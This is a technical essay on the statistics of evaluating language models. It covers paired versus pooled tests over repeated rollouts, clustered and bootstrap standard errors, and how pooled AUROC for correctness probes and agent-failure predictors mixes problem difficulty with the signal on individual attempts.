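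Question difficulty can't account for this, but the two answers in a pair can differ in other ways. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the rest. A simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the held-out pairs, about as often as the probe. The early part of an answer therefore seems to predict success beyond what difficulty explains, but these pairs provide little evidence that the hidden states add information beyond what is in the text.

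Models differ in which questions are mixed, which makes them harder to compare. When Kirin gave the same questions to a sibling of the first model, 74 were mixed and the probe was right in 57% of 102 pairs, about 15 points lower than for the first model. This doesn't establish that the signal is weaker in the sibling because, as Kirin points out, the models were inconsistent on different questions. The probe also read only 32 tokens of the sibling's answers, and these contained little reasoning. Using only questions that are mixed for both models would remove the mismatch in questions but would leave even fewer pairs.

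In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues ask whether language models know more facts than they express. Their measure of knowledge keeps the questions that a model never solves. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. They then average these shares over questions.

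One of their questions is about who manufactured the Volvo B58 bus. It has two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model is to generate them orders three of the pairs correctly, while a probe on the model's hidden states orders all eight correctly. A tie counts as a failure under this definition, whereas AUROC would give it half a point. Each distinct answer counts once, however often the model produced it.

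Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. For 56% of the questions, none was correct. They would have had to drop those questions, but they added the reference answer to the list whenever the model had not produced it. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every incorrect one. They discarded the roughly 8% of questions where every sampled answer was correct, and note that they could have given these a score of 1 instead.

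The result therefore covers far more questions than one based on mixed outcomes alone. But an answer that the model almost never generates can reveal knowledge encoded in the model without helping to choose among its actual rollouts.

### Weighting by problem or by pair

A problem with 8 correct and 8 incorrect rollouts yields 8 × 8 = 64 outcome pairs, and one with 15 correct and 1 incorrect yields 15. If every pair counts equally, the first problem has more than four times the weight of the second. Suppose a score ranks 48 of the first problem's 64 pairs correctly and all of the second problem's 15 pairs. Averaging the two problems' AUROCs gives (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875, whereas pooling the pairs gives 63/79 = 0.80.

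Weighting by pair gives an average that mostly reflects the problems the model solves about half the time. Weighting by problem treats all mixed problems equally, but some of their AUROCs are very noisy. On the 15–1 problem, the AUROC depends entirely on where the single incorrect rollout falls in the ranking. If the score is useless and has no ties, the standard deviation of one problem's AUROC is 0.15 for an 8–8 split and 0.31 for a 15–1 split. For such a score, with the same number of rollouts for every problem, weighting by pair gives the most precise average.

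When a score works better on some problems than others, the weights given to problems also change what the average means, so they should be chosen to suit its intended use. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) studies a way to choose a final answer from many rollouts. The method cuts off each rollout's reasoning, by default after three-quarters of its length, and has the model finish it again. An answer that reappears gets more weight in a vote. Each problem counts once towards the vote's accuracy, and the vote compares only answers to the same problem. Iwase and colleagues therefore calculate an AUROC for each mixed problem and average over problems. A pooled AUROC would also reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

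In one of their settings, a science benchmark on which the model's pass@1 was about 34%, 73 problems were mixed and the average AUROC was 0.719. The weighting matters a good deal here because, with 128 rollouts per problem, a 64–64 split gives 4,096 pairs and a 127–1 split gives 127, so pooling the pairs would give the first problem 32 times the weight of the second. It matters much less with Kirin's four answers per question, since a 2–2 split gives four pairs and a 3–1 split gives three.

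### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Another way to give each problem a single entry is to reduce all its rollouts to one difference, such as the mean probe score of the correct rollouts minus that of the incorrect ones. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether such differences tend to be positive:

1. Calculate the difference for each mixed problem and drop any that are zero.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest.
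3. Add up the ranks of the negative differences.
4. Compare this sum with the sums that would arise if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

Suppose six problems have differences of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02. The only negative difference is the second smallest in absolute value, so the sum of negative ranks is 2. Three of the 64 possible sign patterns give a sum of 2 or less. Doubling 3/64 to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.094. The exact McNemar calculation for five wins and one loss gives 0.22 because it does not account for how small the loss was.

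Yeung and Ramaswamy report p-values below 10⁻⁷ from this test on their Countdown rollouts, both before and after reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the probe tends to score correct rollouts higher than incorrect ones on the same problem. But they do not say how they formed the pairs or how large the differences were, and readers can't infer either from the p-value. If just 25 problems all had a difference of +0.001, the exact p-value would be 2/2²⁵, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

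The number of problems behind the test is also unclear. The students' list of limitations gives "matched-pair denominators 218-244" without explaining the range. It most likely means that 218 to 244 of the 406 problems (54% to 60%) were mixed, depending on the analysis. About 358 would be mixed if success probabilities were evenly spread, so on this reading the model solved many of the puzzles almost always or almost never. With 218 problems, a p-value of 10⁻⁷ requires positive differences to make up about 71% of the rank total. The reported result is therefore compatible with anything from a moderate tendency to a perfect separation.

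Yeung and Ramaswamy also cite the p-values for their two model sizes as evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the probe's signal. Small p-values before and after training can't show this, since both could come from effects of the same size. The mean per-problem AUROC, which rose from 0.882 to 0.927 in the smaller model, is more relevant. But the paper gives no interval for the increase, and accuracy rose from 29% to 55% during training, so the set of mixed problems, those with both correct and incorrect rollouts, probably changed. Reporting the median change, with an interval, for problems that were mixed both before and after training would show whether the signal became stronger on the same problems.

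## Comparing two models with one rollout per problem or with all of them

McNemar's test takes one result per model on each problem, but evaluators often have many more, such as the 16 rollouts per problem from each Countdown model. Yeung and Ramaswamy compared their models once counting every rollout as an independent observation and once using a single rollout per problem. Averaging each model's 16 rollouts on a problem and then comparing the models problem by problem would use the data better than either analysis.

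### The Countdown gain under two analyses

On the 500 evaluation problems, the baseline model, trained only on the checker's mark, gave a correct first answer in 58.3% of rollouts. The model whose reward included the probe score did so in 61.1%, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. That reward gave a wrong answer at most 0.1, however highly the probe rated it.

Yeung and Ramaswamy report a z-score of about 3.6 from per-rollout pooling and a p-value of about 0.18 from the one-rollout-per-problem analysis. They don't give formulas, but the ordinary standard error for two separate samples reproduces both numbers:

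- With n = 8,000 for each model, the standard error is √(0.583 × 0.417/8,000 + 0.611 × 0.389/8,000) = 0.0078. Dividing 0.028 by this gives z = 3.6.
- With n = 500, the standard error is four times as large, 0.031, and z is 0.90. The one-sided p-value, which counts only chance results in the new model's favour, is 0.18. The two-sided p-value is 0.37.

This is a reconstruction, and the students may have calculated 0.18 differently. A paired, two-sided test on one rollout per problem would also give a p-value of 0.18 if the new model led by 14 problems and the two models disagreed on about 109 of the 500.

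A smaller result gives some support to the one-sided reading. In another experiment, the students sampled eight rollouts per problem at each training step and trained the model on only the four with the highest probe scores. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, 1.5 points above the baseline. They describe this gain too as significant under pooling but not with one rollout per problem. With one rollout per problem (n = 500), z is only 0.48. The pooled z-score is 1.93, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p = 0.027) but not quite in a two-sided one (p = 0.054). The support is weak because rounding in the published accuracies could have hidden a slightly larger gain, which might pass the two-sided test as well.

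The 2.8-point gain also depends on which answer is scored. It falls to 1.0 point when the last answer is used, and even pooling gives a z-score of only 1.3. The students mention that smaller analyses of 50 and 200 problems also showed a gain, but these are not independent confirmation if those problems were among the 500.

### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose model A solves a particular problem with probability pA and model B with probability pB. The true gain on that problem is pA − pB. An evaluator who samples K rollouts from each model measures the gain with some error, and the variance of the average gain over n problems follows in three steps:

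1. On one problem, the sampling error has variance pA(1 − pA)/K + pB(1 − pB)/K. Let vA and vB be the averages of pA(1 − pA) and pB(1 − pB) over all problems. The average sampling variance is then (vA + vB)/K.
2. The true gain differs from problem to problem. Call its variance w. If A is 2.8 points better on every problem, w is 0. If A is 17.8 points better on half the problems and 12.2 points worse on the other half, the average gain is still 2.8 points, but w is 0.15² = 0.0225.
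3. The sampling error is unrelated to the true gain, so the two variances add up. Averaging over n independently drawn problems divides the sum by n.

The result is:

variance of the measured gain = [w + (vA + vB)/K]/n

Miller published this expression in 2024 as part of a formula for sample size, with w written as ω² and v as σ². More rollouts per problem reduce only the second term, while more problems reduce both.

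Per-rollout pooling uses a different variance. Let tA be the variance of model A's success probability between problems, and tB the same for B. For answers marked right or wrong, a model's accuracy a satisfies a(1 − a) = t + v, so the pooled variance is:

(tA + tB + vA + vB)/(nK)

The v terms are the same in both expressions, so pooling is overconfident only if w is greater than (tA + tB)/K. If the models have equal t and their success probabilities have correlation r across problems, w is 2t(1 − r), and the condition becomes r < 1 − 1/K. With 16 rollouts per problem, pooling is overconfident if the correlation is below 0.94. Above that level it is too cautious, because its formula counts the problems' shared difficulty as noise, even though that difficulty affects both models almost equally.

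An unpaired test with one rollout per problem uses the variance (tA + tB + vA + vB)/n, but the true variance of a single-rollout comparison is (w + vA + vB)/n. Since w equals tA + tB minus twice the covariance of the success probabilities, the test is too conservative whenever the two models tend to do badly on the same problems. It is even more conservative if the measured gain is an average over all 16 rollouts, as in the reconstruction above.

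The Countdown models each have accuracy near 60%, so v + t is about 0.24 for each. The table shows the z-score for a gain of 2.8 points at two values of w, assuming an even split, v = t = 0.12. The two values of w correspond to standard deviations of 15 and 30 points in the true gain across problems.

| Analysis | z if w = 0.0225 | z if w = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts, pooled as independent | 3.6 | 3.6 |
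| One rollout per problem, unpaired | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One rollout per problem, paired | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| All rollouts averaged by problem, unpaired | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All rollouts averaged by problem, paired | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Only the last row uses both the repeated rollouts and the pairing. Its two-sided p-value is 0.001 for the smaller w and 0.053 for the larger. With these values of v, the gain is significant at the 5% level if w is below 0.087, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 29 points.

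The design effect also applies to differences. The relevant intraclass correlation is w/(w + vA + vB), the share of the variation in single-rollout differences that comes from differences between problems. For w = 0.0225 it is 0.086, so the design effect is 2.3 and the 8,000 pairs of rollouts are equivalent to about 3,500 independent pairs. For w = 0.09 they are equivalent to about 1,570. For measuring one model's accuracy, the correlation would be 0.5, and its 8,000 rollouts would be equivalent to only about 940 independent ones. Extra rollouts are therefore often more useful for comparing two models than for measuring either one.

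### How much gains vary between problems

The students could determine which column of the table applies by calculating the paired standard error from their 16 rollouts per model. Readers can't, because the paper reports only the averages, but other evaluations give some idea of the likely range.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both sources of variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. For most pairs, the sampling variance of a single-rollout comparison was larger than w. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, the standard error from differences between problems was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. If the Countdown models followed that pattern, w would be below 0.06 and z would be at least 2.3.

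Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model), using 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error from differences between tasks was about a sixth of that from sampling. A paired analysis of single answers gave a z-score of 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The two Countdown models also shared a starting checkpoint. If the ratio of standard errors were the same for them, w would be about 0.007 and z about 4.3, higher than under pooling.

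But w can also be large. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed ran five small models on multiple-choice questions, five times with instructions to reason first and five times with instructions to answer directly. On maths questions, the intraclass correlation of the difference was 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B. Using five runs instead of one narrowed the confidence interval by only 3% for Gemma but by more than half for Qwen. Qwen's interval with five runs was −1.6 to −0.4 points. With one run, it would have been roughly −2.3 to 0.3, which includes zero.

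Six of Indeed's ten comparisons had correlations above 0.27, the level below which the Countdown gain would not be significant. But Indeed used a temperature of 0, which reduces sampling variance and so raises the correlation, while the Countdown rollouts used a temperature of 1. Asking a model to reason first is also a larger change than adjusting its reward. Wang's results for runs from a shared checkpoint are therefore the closer match, and on balance the 2.8-point difference between these two trained models is probably real. That doesn't show that the new reward works better in general, because the students trained each model only once.

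The even split between v and t is also an assumption. It agrees with a beta distribution that Wang found to fit success probabilities well on several benchmarks. Under that distribution, about 70% of Countdown problems would have mixed outcomes after 16 rollouts, but the students' count of matched pairs suggests 54% to 60%. If so, v is somewhat below 0.12, and the paired z-score for a given w would be slightly higher than in the table.

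### A paired test on problem averages

The simplest good analysis reduces each problem to one number, the difference between the models' shares of correct rollouts. Here is an invented example with four rollouts per model on six problems.

| Problem | A correct | B correct | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
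| 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −0.25 |

The mean difference is 0.083 and the standard deviation of the six differences is 0.204. Dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 0.083, so the test statistic is 1.0. Pooling the 24 rollouts per model gives a standard error of 0.143 and a z-score of 0.58. Pooling overstates the standard error here because the models have similar success rates on most problems. With so few problems, an analyst should take the p-value from a t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. With 500 problems, the t-distribution and the normal distribution give almost the same p-value.

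The calculation doesn't require separate estimates of w and v, because the spread of the six differences reflects both. To estimate w itself, the analyst must subtract (vA + vB)/K from the variance of the per-problem differences. In the Countdown example with w = 0.0225, that variance would be 0.0375, and subtracting 0.015 recovers w. Wang tested this correction on MATH500 with five rollouts per problem. Without it, the estimated variance was typically off by about 70%. The error was still that large when Wang resampled the problems to create a set of 2,000, because each problem contributed the same bias.

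Miller recommends that developers publish the correlation between two models' per-problem scores along with each model's standard error. Readers can then calculate the paired standard error themselves:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If w is 0.0225 and rollouts are averaged by problem, each Countdown model's accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.85. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.87 points for the difference in accuracy. Ignoring the correlation gives 2.3 points, so an analyst who correctly allows for repeated rollouts can still miss a real gain by forgetting that both models answered the same problems.

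*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library for such comparisons. One of its tests repeatedly flips the sign of each problem's difference at random to see how often chance produces an average as large as the observed one. Each difference must be averaged over the problem's rollouts, because flipping rollouts individually would treat them as independent. The test needs results for each problem, but Chandrahas had only overall accuracies when reanalysing nine models' published scores on a general-knowledge benchmark, so that comparison was unpaired. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A paired test might have separated some of those models.

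### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error starts from individual rollouts and adds a term for every two rollouts on the same problem to account for how strongly they vary together. When every problem has the same number of rollouts, applying this to the differences between two models gives almost exactly the paired result above. The two differ only by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is a 0.1% difference for 500 problems.

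Clustering is more useful when the problems themselves come in groups. Miller's examples include MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for an Anthropic model, and clustering the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage tripled the standard error. An evaluator who samples 16 rollouts for every MGSM question should still cluster by the original 250 problems. In a Countdown test, a puzzle and a reordered copy of it belong in the same cluster.

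Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. A post in the World Bank's *Tools of the trade* series says this is a problem with about 30 clusters or fewer, and reports that clustered versions of the bootstrap are less biased in that range. This would be a concern for a test with many rollouts on 20 difficult tasks, but it isn't with 500 Countdown problems.

### The problem-clustered bootstrap

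The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by recalculating the result on resampled data. To compare two models:

1. Draw n problems at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats.
2. For each drawn problem, include every rollout from both models.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Both models must use the same draw of problems in each repetition, otherwise the pairing is lost.

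Indeed's engineers simulated several versions of the bootstrap for a single model's accuracy, with 200 problems and five runs on each. They repeated the experiment 2,000 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true accuracy of 70%.

| What each resample includes | Intervals containing the true accuracy | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| All five runs for each drawn problem | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
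| Five runs redrawn at random within each problem | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| One random run for each drawn problem | 100% | 12.7 points |
| The most common answer for each drawn problem | 0% | 8.9 points |

Redrawing the runs within each problem counts the sampling noise roughly twice. Using the most common answer fails completely because it measures the accuracy of a majority vote, which is higher here than the accuracy of a single run.

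The version with one random run is similar to the reconstructed Countdown analysis. The estimate is an average over all runs, but the interval is as wide as if there were only one. The interval always contains the true value, but it is more than twice as wide as necessary and would hide many real differences. The simulation exaggerates the excess width because its problems were almost equally difficult, with an intraclass correlation of 0.025. The excess shrinks as the correlation rises.

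Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. In Indeed's simulation, the ordinary formula for problem averages performed as well as the bootstrap, with 94.7% coverage and intervals of almost the same width. The bootstrap is most useful for statistics without a convenient formula.

### Mixed models

A mixed model is a regression that estimates the average difference between language models while treating the problems as random draws from a larger population. Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that a closely related method, repeated-measures analysis of variance, gives the same result as Miller's paired test when there are two models and one score per problem. Both methods have the advantage of extending to several models and to groups of unequal size.

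Analysts have to specify which kinds of variation to include, and mistakes are easy to make. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects and at first included a random effect for the subject but not for the question. Omitting the question effect lost the benefit of pairing and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding it reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired test.

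A regression on repeated rollouts requires another term. If it has only one random effect per problem, shared by both models, it assumes that the true gain is the same on every problem. For the Countdown example with w = 0.09, this would give a z-score of about 4.7 instead of the correct 1.9, which is even more overconfident than pooling. Adding a random effect for each combination of problem and model avoids this by allowing the gain to vary across problems. Mandujano Reyes did not need this term because there was only one score for each combination.

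Linear mixed models are also approximate for answers marked right or wrong. Mandujano Reyes recommends checking them against a rank-based test or a logistic mixed model. The logistic model is designed for binary outcomes but gives the gain in log-odds, which an analyst must convert to percentage points. For comparing two models with equal numbers of rollouts, a paired test on problem averages is simpler and less prone to error.

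Comparing more models also requires correcting for the number of comparisons. Of the 15 pairs among the six models, five differed significantly in paired tests at the 5% level, but only three did after a correction for 15 comparisons. The Countdown study compares at least two new training methods with the baseline. The simplest correction for two comparisons would halve the threshold to 2.5%. At that threshold, the 2.8-point gain would be significant if w were 0.0225 but not if it were 0.09.

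### Repeated random selection of one rollout

Keeping one random rollout per problem gives a valid paired test, but the result depends heavily on which rollouts are kept. In the Countdown example, the gain would average 2.8 points across selections, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a selection could easily show a loss of 1 point or a gain of 6. With w = 0.0225, about one selection in five would give a significant gain, so an analyst could get one by trying several selections and reporting the best.

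Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001), in *Within-cluster resampling*, proposed repeating the selection many times and averaging the estimates. A later paper, *Multiple outputation*, describes the same approach for any method that requires independent data, with this procedure for the variance:

1. Select one rollout per model on each problem at random.
2. Estimate the gain and its variance with a method for independent problems.
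3. Repeat many times and average the estimated gains.
4. Average the estimated variances, then subtract the variance of the estimated gains across repetitions.

The subtraction is necessary because the gain from each selection includes noise that averaging removes. With w = 0.0225, the gain from a single selection has a variance of (0.0225 + 0.24)/500 = 0.000525. The variance of the gain between selections is 0.24 × (15/16)/500 = 0.00045. Subtracting leaves 0.000075, whose square root, 0.0087, is the standard error of the paired test on all rollouts. So repeating the one-rollout analysis enough times and combining the results correctly recovers all the information that a single selection discards. Averaging the p-values would not do this, since each one still reflects the noise of a single selection.

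For a difference in accuracy, this is a slow way to get the answer that the paired test gives immediately. The subtraction also needs many selections to be reliable. In this example, the estimated variance would be negative more than a quarter of the time with 20 selections, and the standard error would still typically be off by about 13% with 1,000. *Novel Non-Negative Variance Estimator for (Modified) Within-Cluster Resampling* (2019) proposes another estimator to avoid negative values.

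Repeated selection is more useful when an analyst has a complex method that requires independent observations and has no clustered version. It also gives each problem equal weight when the number of usable rollouts varies. If unreadable answers are excluded, for example, pooling gives less weight to problems with more of them.

### When one rollout per problem is the right choice

Sometimes only one rollout per problem is available, as on many public leaderboards for software tasks. A paired comparison is still better than an unpaired one, and McNemar's test is suitable. Readers who have only the accuracies can use Wang's rule of thumb that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired single-rollout difference is about the same as that of one model's accuracy. For Countdown, that is about 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 from the unpaired formula.

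One rollout per problem also makes sense when adding a problem is almost as easy as adding a rollout, because 8,000 problems with one rollout each give a more precise comparison than 500 with 16. If a model gives the same answer to a problem every time, v is 0 and repeated rollouts add nothing. An evaluator who has several rollouts but wants a quick single-rollout check should decide in advance which one to use, such as the first on every problem.

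Another reason is that the evaluator may want to predict the result of one future run. If two models will each take a test once and the higher score wins, the prediction has to account for the noise of a single run. Averaging many rollouts estimates the models' expected accuracies more precisely, but it doesn't make the outcome of that one test more certain.

Wang illustrates the distinction with 100 true-or-false questions. One model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and the other has a 61% chance. With enough rollouts per question, the 1-point difference is statistically significant. With one rollout per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the models are indistinguishable. If each model answers by majority vote over many rollouts, both approach 100% accuracy and the difference disappears.

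## What an AUROC measures when problems are pooled

Comparing two models on the same problems largely cancels differences in difficulty. Those differences still affect a pooled AUROC, because nearly all of its comparisons are between rollouts from different problems. A score that is higher on easy problems can therefore have a high pooled AUROC, even if it doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

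### Splitting the AUROC in two

AUROC is an average over comparisons, so it splits exactly into an average over same-problem comparisons and an average over the rest. Let L be the share of comparisons in which both rollouts come from the same problem. Then:

pooled AUROC = L × within-problem AUROC + (1 − L) × between-problem AUROC

Here the within-problem AUROC gives every outcome pair equal weight. In the earlier example with six invented rollouts, only one of the nine comparisons was within the same problem, and the incorrect rollout scored higher in it, so the within-problem AUROC was 0. The other eight comparisons contributed 7.5 points, so the between-problem AUROC was 0.94. The formula gives 1/9 × 0 + 8/9 × 0.94 = 0.83, which matches the earlier count.

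L depends only on how many rollouts were correct on each problem. With one rollout per problem, no problem has both a correct and an incorrect rollout, so L is 0. With K rollouts on each of n problems, let s be the share of correct rollouts on a problem and a the share over all problems. A problem then yields K² × s(1 − s) outcome pairs, while the whole set yields n²K² × a(1 − a) comparisons. Dividing the total number of outcome pairs by the number of comparisons gives:

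L = (average of s(1 − s) over problems) / (n × a(1 − a))

The average of s(1 − s) equals a(1 − a) if every problem has the same share of correct rollouts, and is smaller otherwise. So L is at most 1/n, no matter how many rollouts the evaluator samples.

For the Countdown study, with 406 problems and 16 rollouts each, the limit is 1/406, or about 0.0025. Each problem can yield at most 8 × 8 = 64 outcome pairs, so the whole set can yield at most 25,984, out of about 10.4 million comparisons. If the probe went from chance to perfect within problems and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise by little more than 0.001.

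Keeping one rollout per problem keeps the error bar valid, but it leaves no pairs of correct and incorrect rollouts on the same problem, so it can't show whether a score depends on the attempt or only on the problem's difficulty. Sampling more rollouts per problem provides these pairs, but they have almost no effect on the pooled AUROC, so an analyst has to examine them separately.

### How far difficulty alone can go

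Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, study agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools along the way. They give an example with two repair tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose every run's score is simply the success rate of its task. The 10 successes and 10 failures make 100 comparisons:

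- In 81, a success on the easy task has a higher score than a failure on the hard one, for 81 points.
- In 18, both runs are on the same task and their scores tie, for 9 points.
- In one, the only success on the hard task has a lower score than the only failure on the easy task, for 0 points.

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the score contains no information about any individual run. Within each problem the AUROC is exactly 0.5, as it is for any score that gives all runs of a problem the same value.

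With many problems, the best score that depends only on difficulty is the success probability itself. Its pooled AUROC is:

1/2 + D / (4a(1 − a))

where D is the average gap between the success probabilities of two randomly chosen problems. If the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, D is 1/3 and the AUROC is 0.83. If half the problems have a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, D is 0.4 and the AUROC is 0.90. The more uneven the difficulty, the higher this ceiling.

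Evaluators don't know the success probabilities, but they can score each attempt by the share of other attempts at the same problem that were correct. Bulut did this for 192,315 public solutions to 91,573 maths problems, all generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For 92% of the problems, each attempt could be scored from only one other, yet the pooled AUROC was 0.873. For a different model's attempts at 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts per question, it was 0.917. Published AUROCs for probes of hidden states lie between 0.79 and 0.95, so a score that ignores the text of both the question and the attempt can match many of them.

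Within a problem, this leave-one-out pass rate scores every incorrect attempt higher than every correct one. If 8 of 16 attempts are correct, a correct attempt has 7 correct attempts among the other 15, while an incorrect one has 8. The within-problem AUROC is therefore 0, but only because each attempt is left out of its own score. The right reference for a score without information about the attempt is still 0.5.

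### An early signal that vanishes within problems

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) asked how early a model's hidden states predict whether its answer will be correct. Qwen3-8B answered each of 1,500 competition maths problems from the MATH benchmark once. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. David concluded that reasoning models assess their own success within a few tokens.

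Half the problems came from the benchmark's two easiest levels and half from its two hardest. The model solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones, so a score based only on a problem's group would have an AUROC of 0.77. When David tested the probe on each group separately, its AUROC at the fourth token was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. Problems within a group still vary in difficulty, so these figures could also reflect differences between problems rather than between attempts. With only one attempt per problem, David couldn't compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem.

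Bulut reconstructed this experiment with a public dataset in which another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had written 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. The pooled evaluation used eight solutions per problem. The within-problem evaluation used all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems with enough variation in outcomes. These 22 problems accounted for 94% of all failures.

| Score | Evaluation | AUROC | 95% interval |
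|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at token 4 | Pooled | 0.849 | 0.735 to 0.919 |
| Probe at token 4 | Within problem, weighted by failures | 0.496 | 0.466 to 0.527 |
| Probe at token 4 | Within problem, weighted by outcome pairs | 0.515 | 0.481 to 0.562 |
| Pass rate of the other 255 attempts | Pooled | 0.981 | 0.955 to 0.991 |

The probe reproduced David's pooled result but did no better than chance within problems. The same was true at all ten positions Bulut tested, from token 4 to token 512. The high pooled figure therefore came mostly from differences between problems, and the probe captured these differences less well than the pass rate did.

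The pooled AUROC also fell to 0.586 by token 16 and stayed at around 0.55 to 0.58 from token 32. Bulut attributes this to information about the prompt in the first hidden states, which fades as the model writes. But David's probe kept an AUROC of around 0.8 for roughly the first 100 tokens. The two studies used different models and problems, so the reconstruction is good evidence about the four-token result but weaker evidence about David's later results.

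A probe fitted on all problems together might miss a signal that exists only within individual problems. After reporting the planned results, Bulut checked this in two ways. The first was to subtract each problem's average hidden state before fitting the probe, which removes most of the information that identifies the problem. The within-problem AUROC was still at chance at token 4, but it reached 0.556 at token 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) and was between 0.52 and 0.54 at later positions.

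The other check fitted a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. At token 4, three probes had clearly higher AUROCs than the others (0.92, 0.84 and 0.78). With shuffled labels, the highest of the 22 values ranged from 0.53 to 0.76, so the third result is only slightly above the chance range. In the two problems with the strongest signal, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones. The model had apparently skipped most of its reasoning in the failed solutions, and its hidden states differed from the first tokens onward.

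These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect an average weighted by failures. The average can therefore be near chance even if there is a useful signal on a few problems where the model rarely fails. The experiment is also limited to maths and linear probes, and Bulut read the hidden states from a compressed copy of the model, whose most likely next token matched the original text about 91% of the time.

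### The same pattern in agents

If operators could detect a failing agent early, they could stop it and save the cost of the remaining steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether existing predictors make this possible, using datasets in which the same model attempts the same task repeatedly. The largest contains 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on 3,591 software tasks. When its runs are pooled, only about 0.025% of the comparisons are between runs by the same model on the same task.

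One paper compared a "difficulty oracle", which used only the model's failure rate on the task, with predictors that used the first few turns of a run.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |

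The oracle has by far the highest pooled AUROC, but it would be useless for deciding which of two runs on the same task to stop. The other predictors contain some information about the run, and it grows as the run continues. Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could by itself produce such a rise, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed set of 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. In this set, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

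The rise does not occur in every dataset. In 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first 20 turns, while the pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. In a third dataset with 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for more capable models, but these models also differed in other ways.

Hidden states did not help much either. Probes on two open models had an average within-task AUROC of about 0.51 over the first ten turns. For one of these models, the data ruled out values above roughly 0.55, so a small signal remains possible. A simple classifier that used only the length of the run so far had a within-task AUROC of 0.50, but its pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at each of the four points tested. An evaluator who looked only at pooled figures could have concluded that length was the better monitor.

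### What the Countdown figures support

Yeung and Ramaswamy report a pooled AUROC of 0.980 for the probe at the end of their trained 0.5B model's reasoning, although some passages of their paper give 0.982. The AUROCs for individual problems average 0.927. A probe at random positions in the reasoning, which they call neutral tokens, has a pooled AUROC of 0.562.

The AUROC of 0.980 comes almost entirely from comparing rollouts of different problems, but difficulty alone probably can't explain it. If success probabilities follow a symmetric beta distribution and 54% to 60% of the problems have mixed outcomes, as the students' count of matched pairs suggests, the best score based only on difficulty would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.94 or 0.95. The probe's higher figure suggests that it also responds to something in the rollouts themselves. This estimate depends on how one reads the count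 of matched pairs. The students could replace it with a measurement, without drawing new samples, by scoring each rollout with the pass rate of the other 15 on the same problem.

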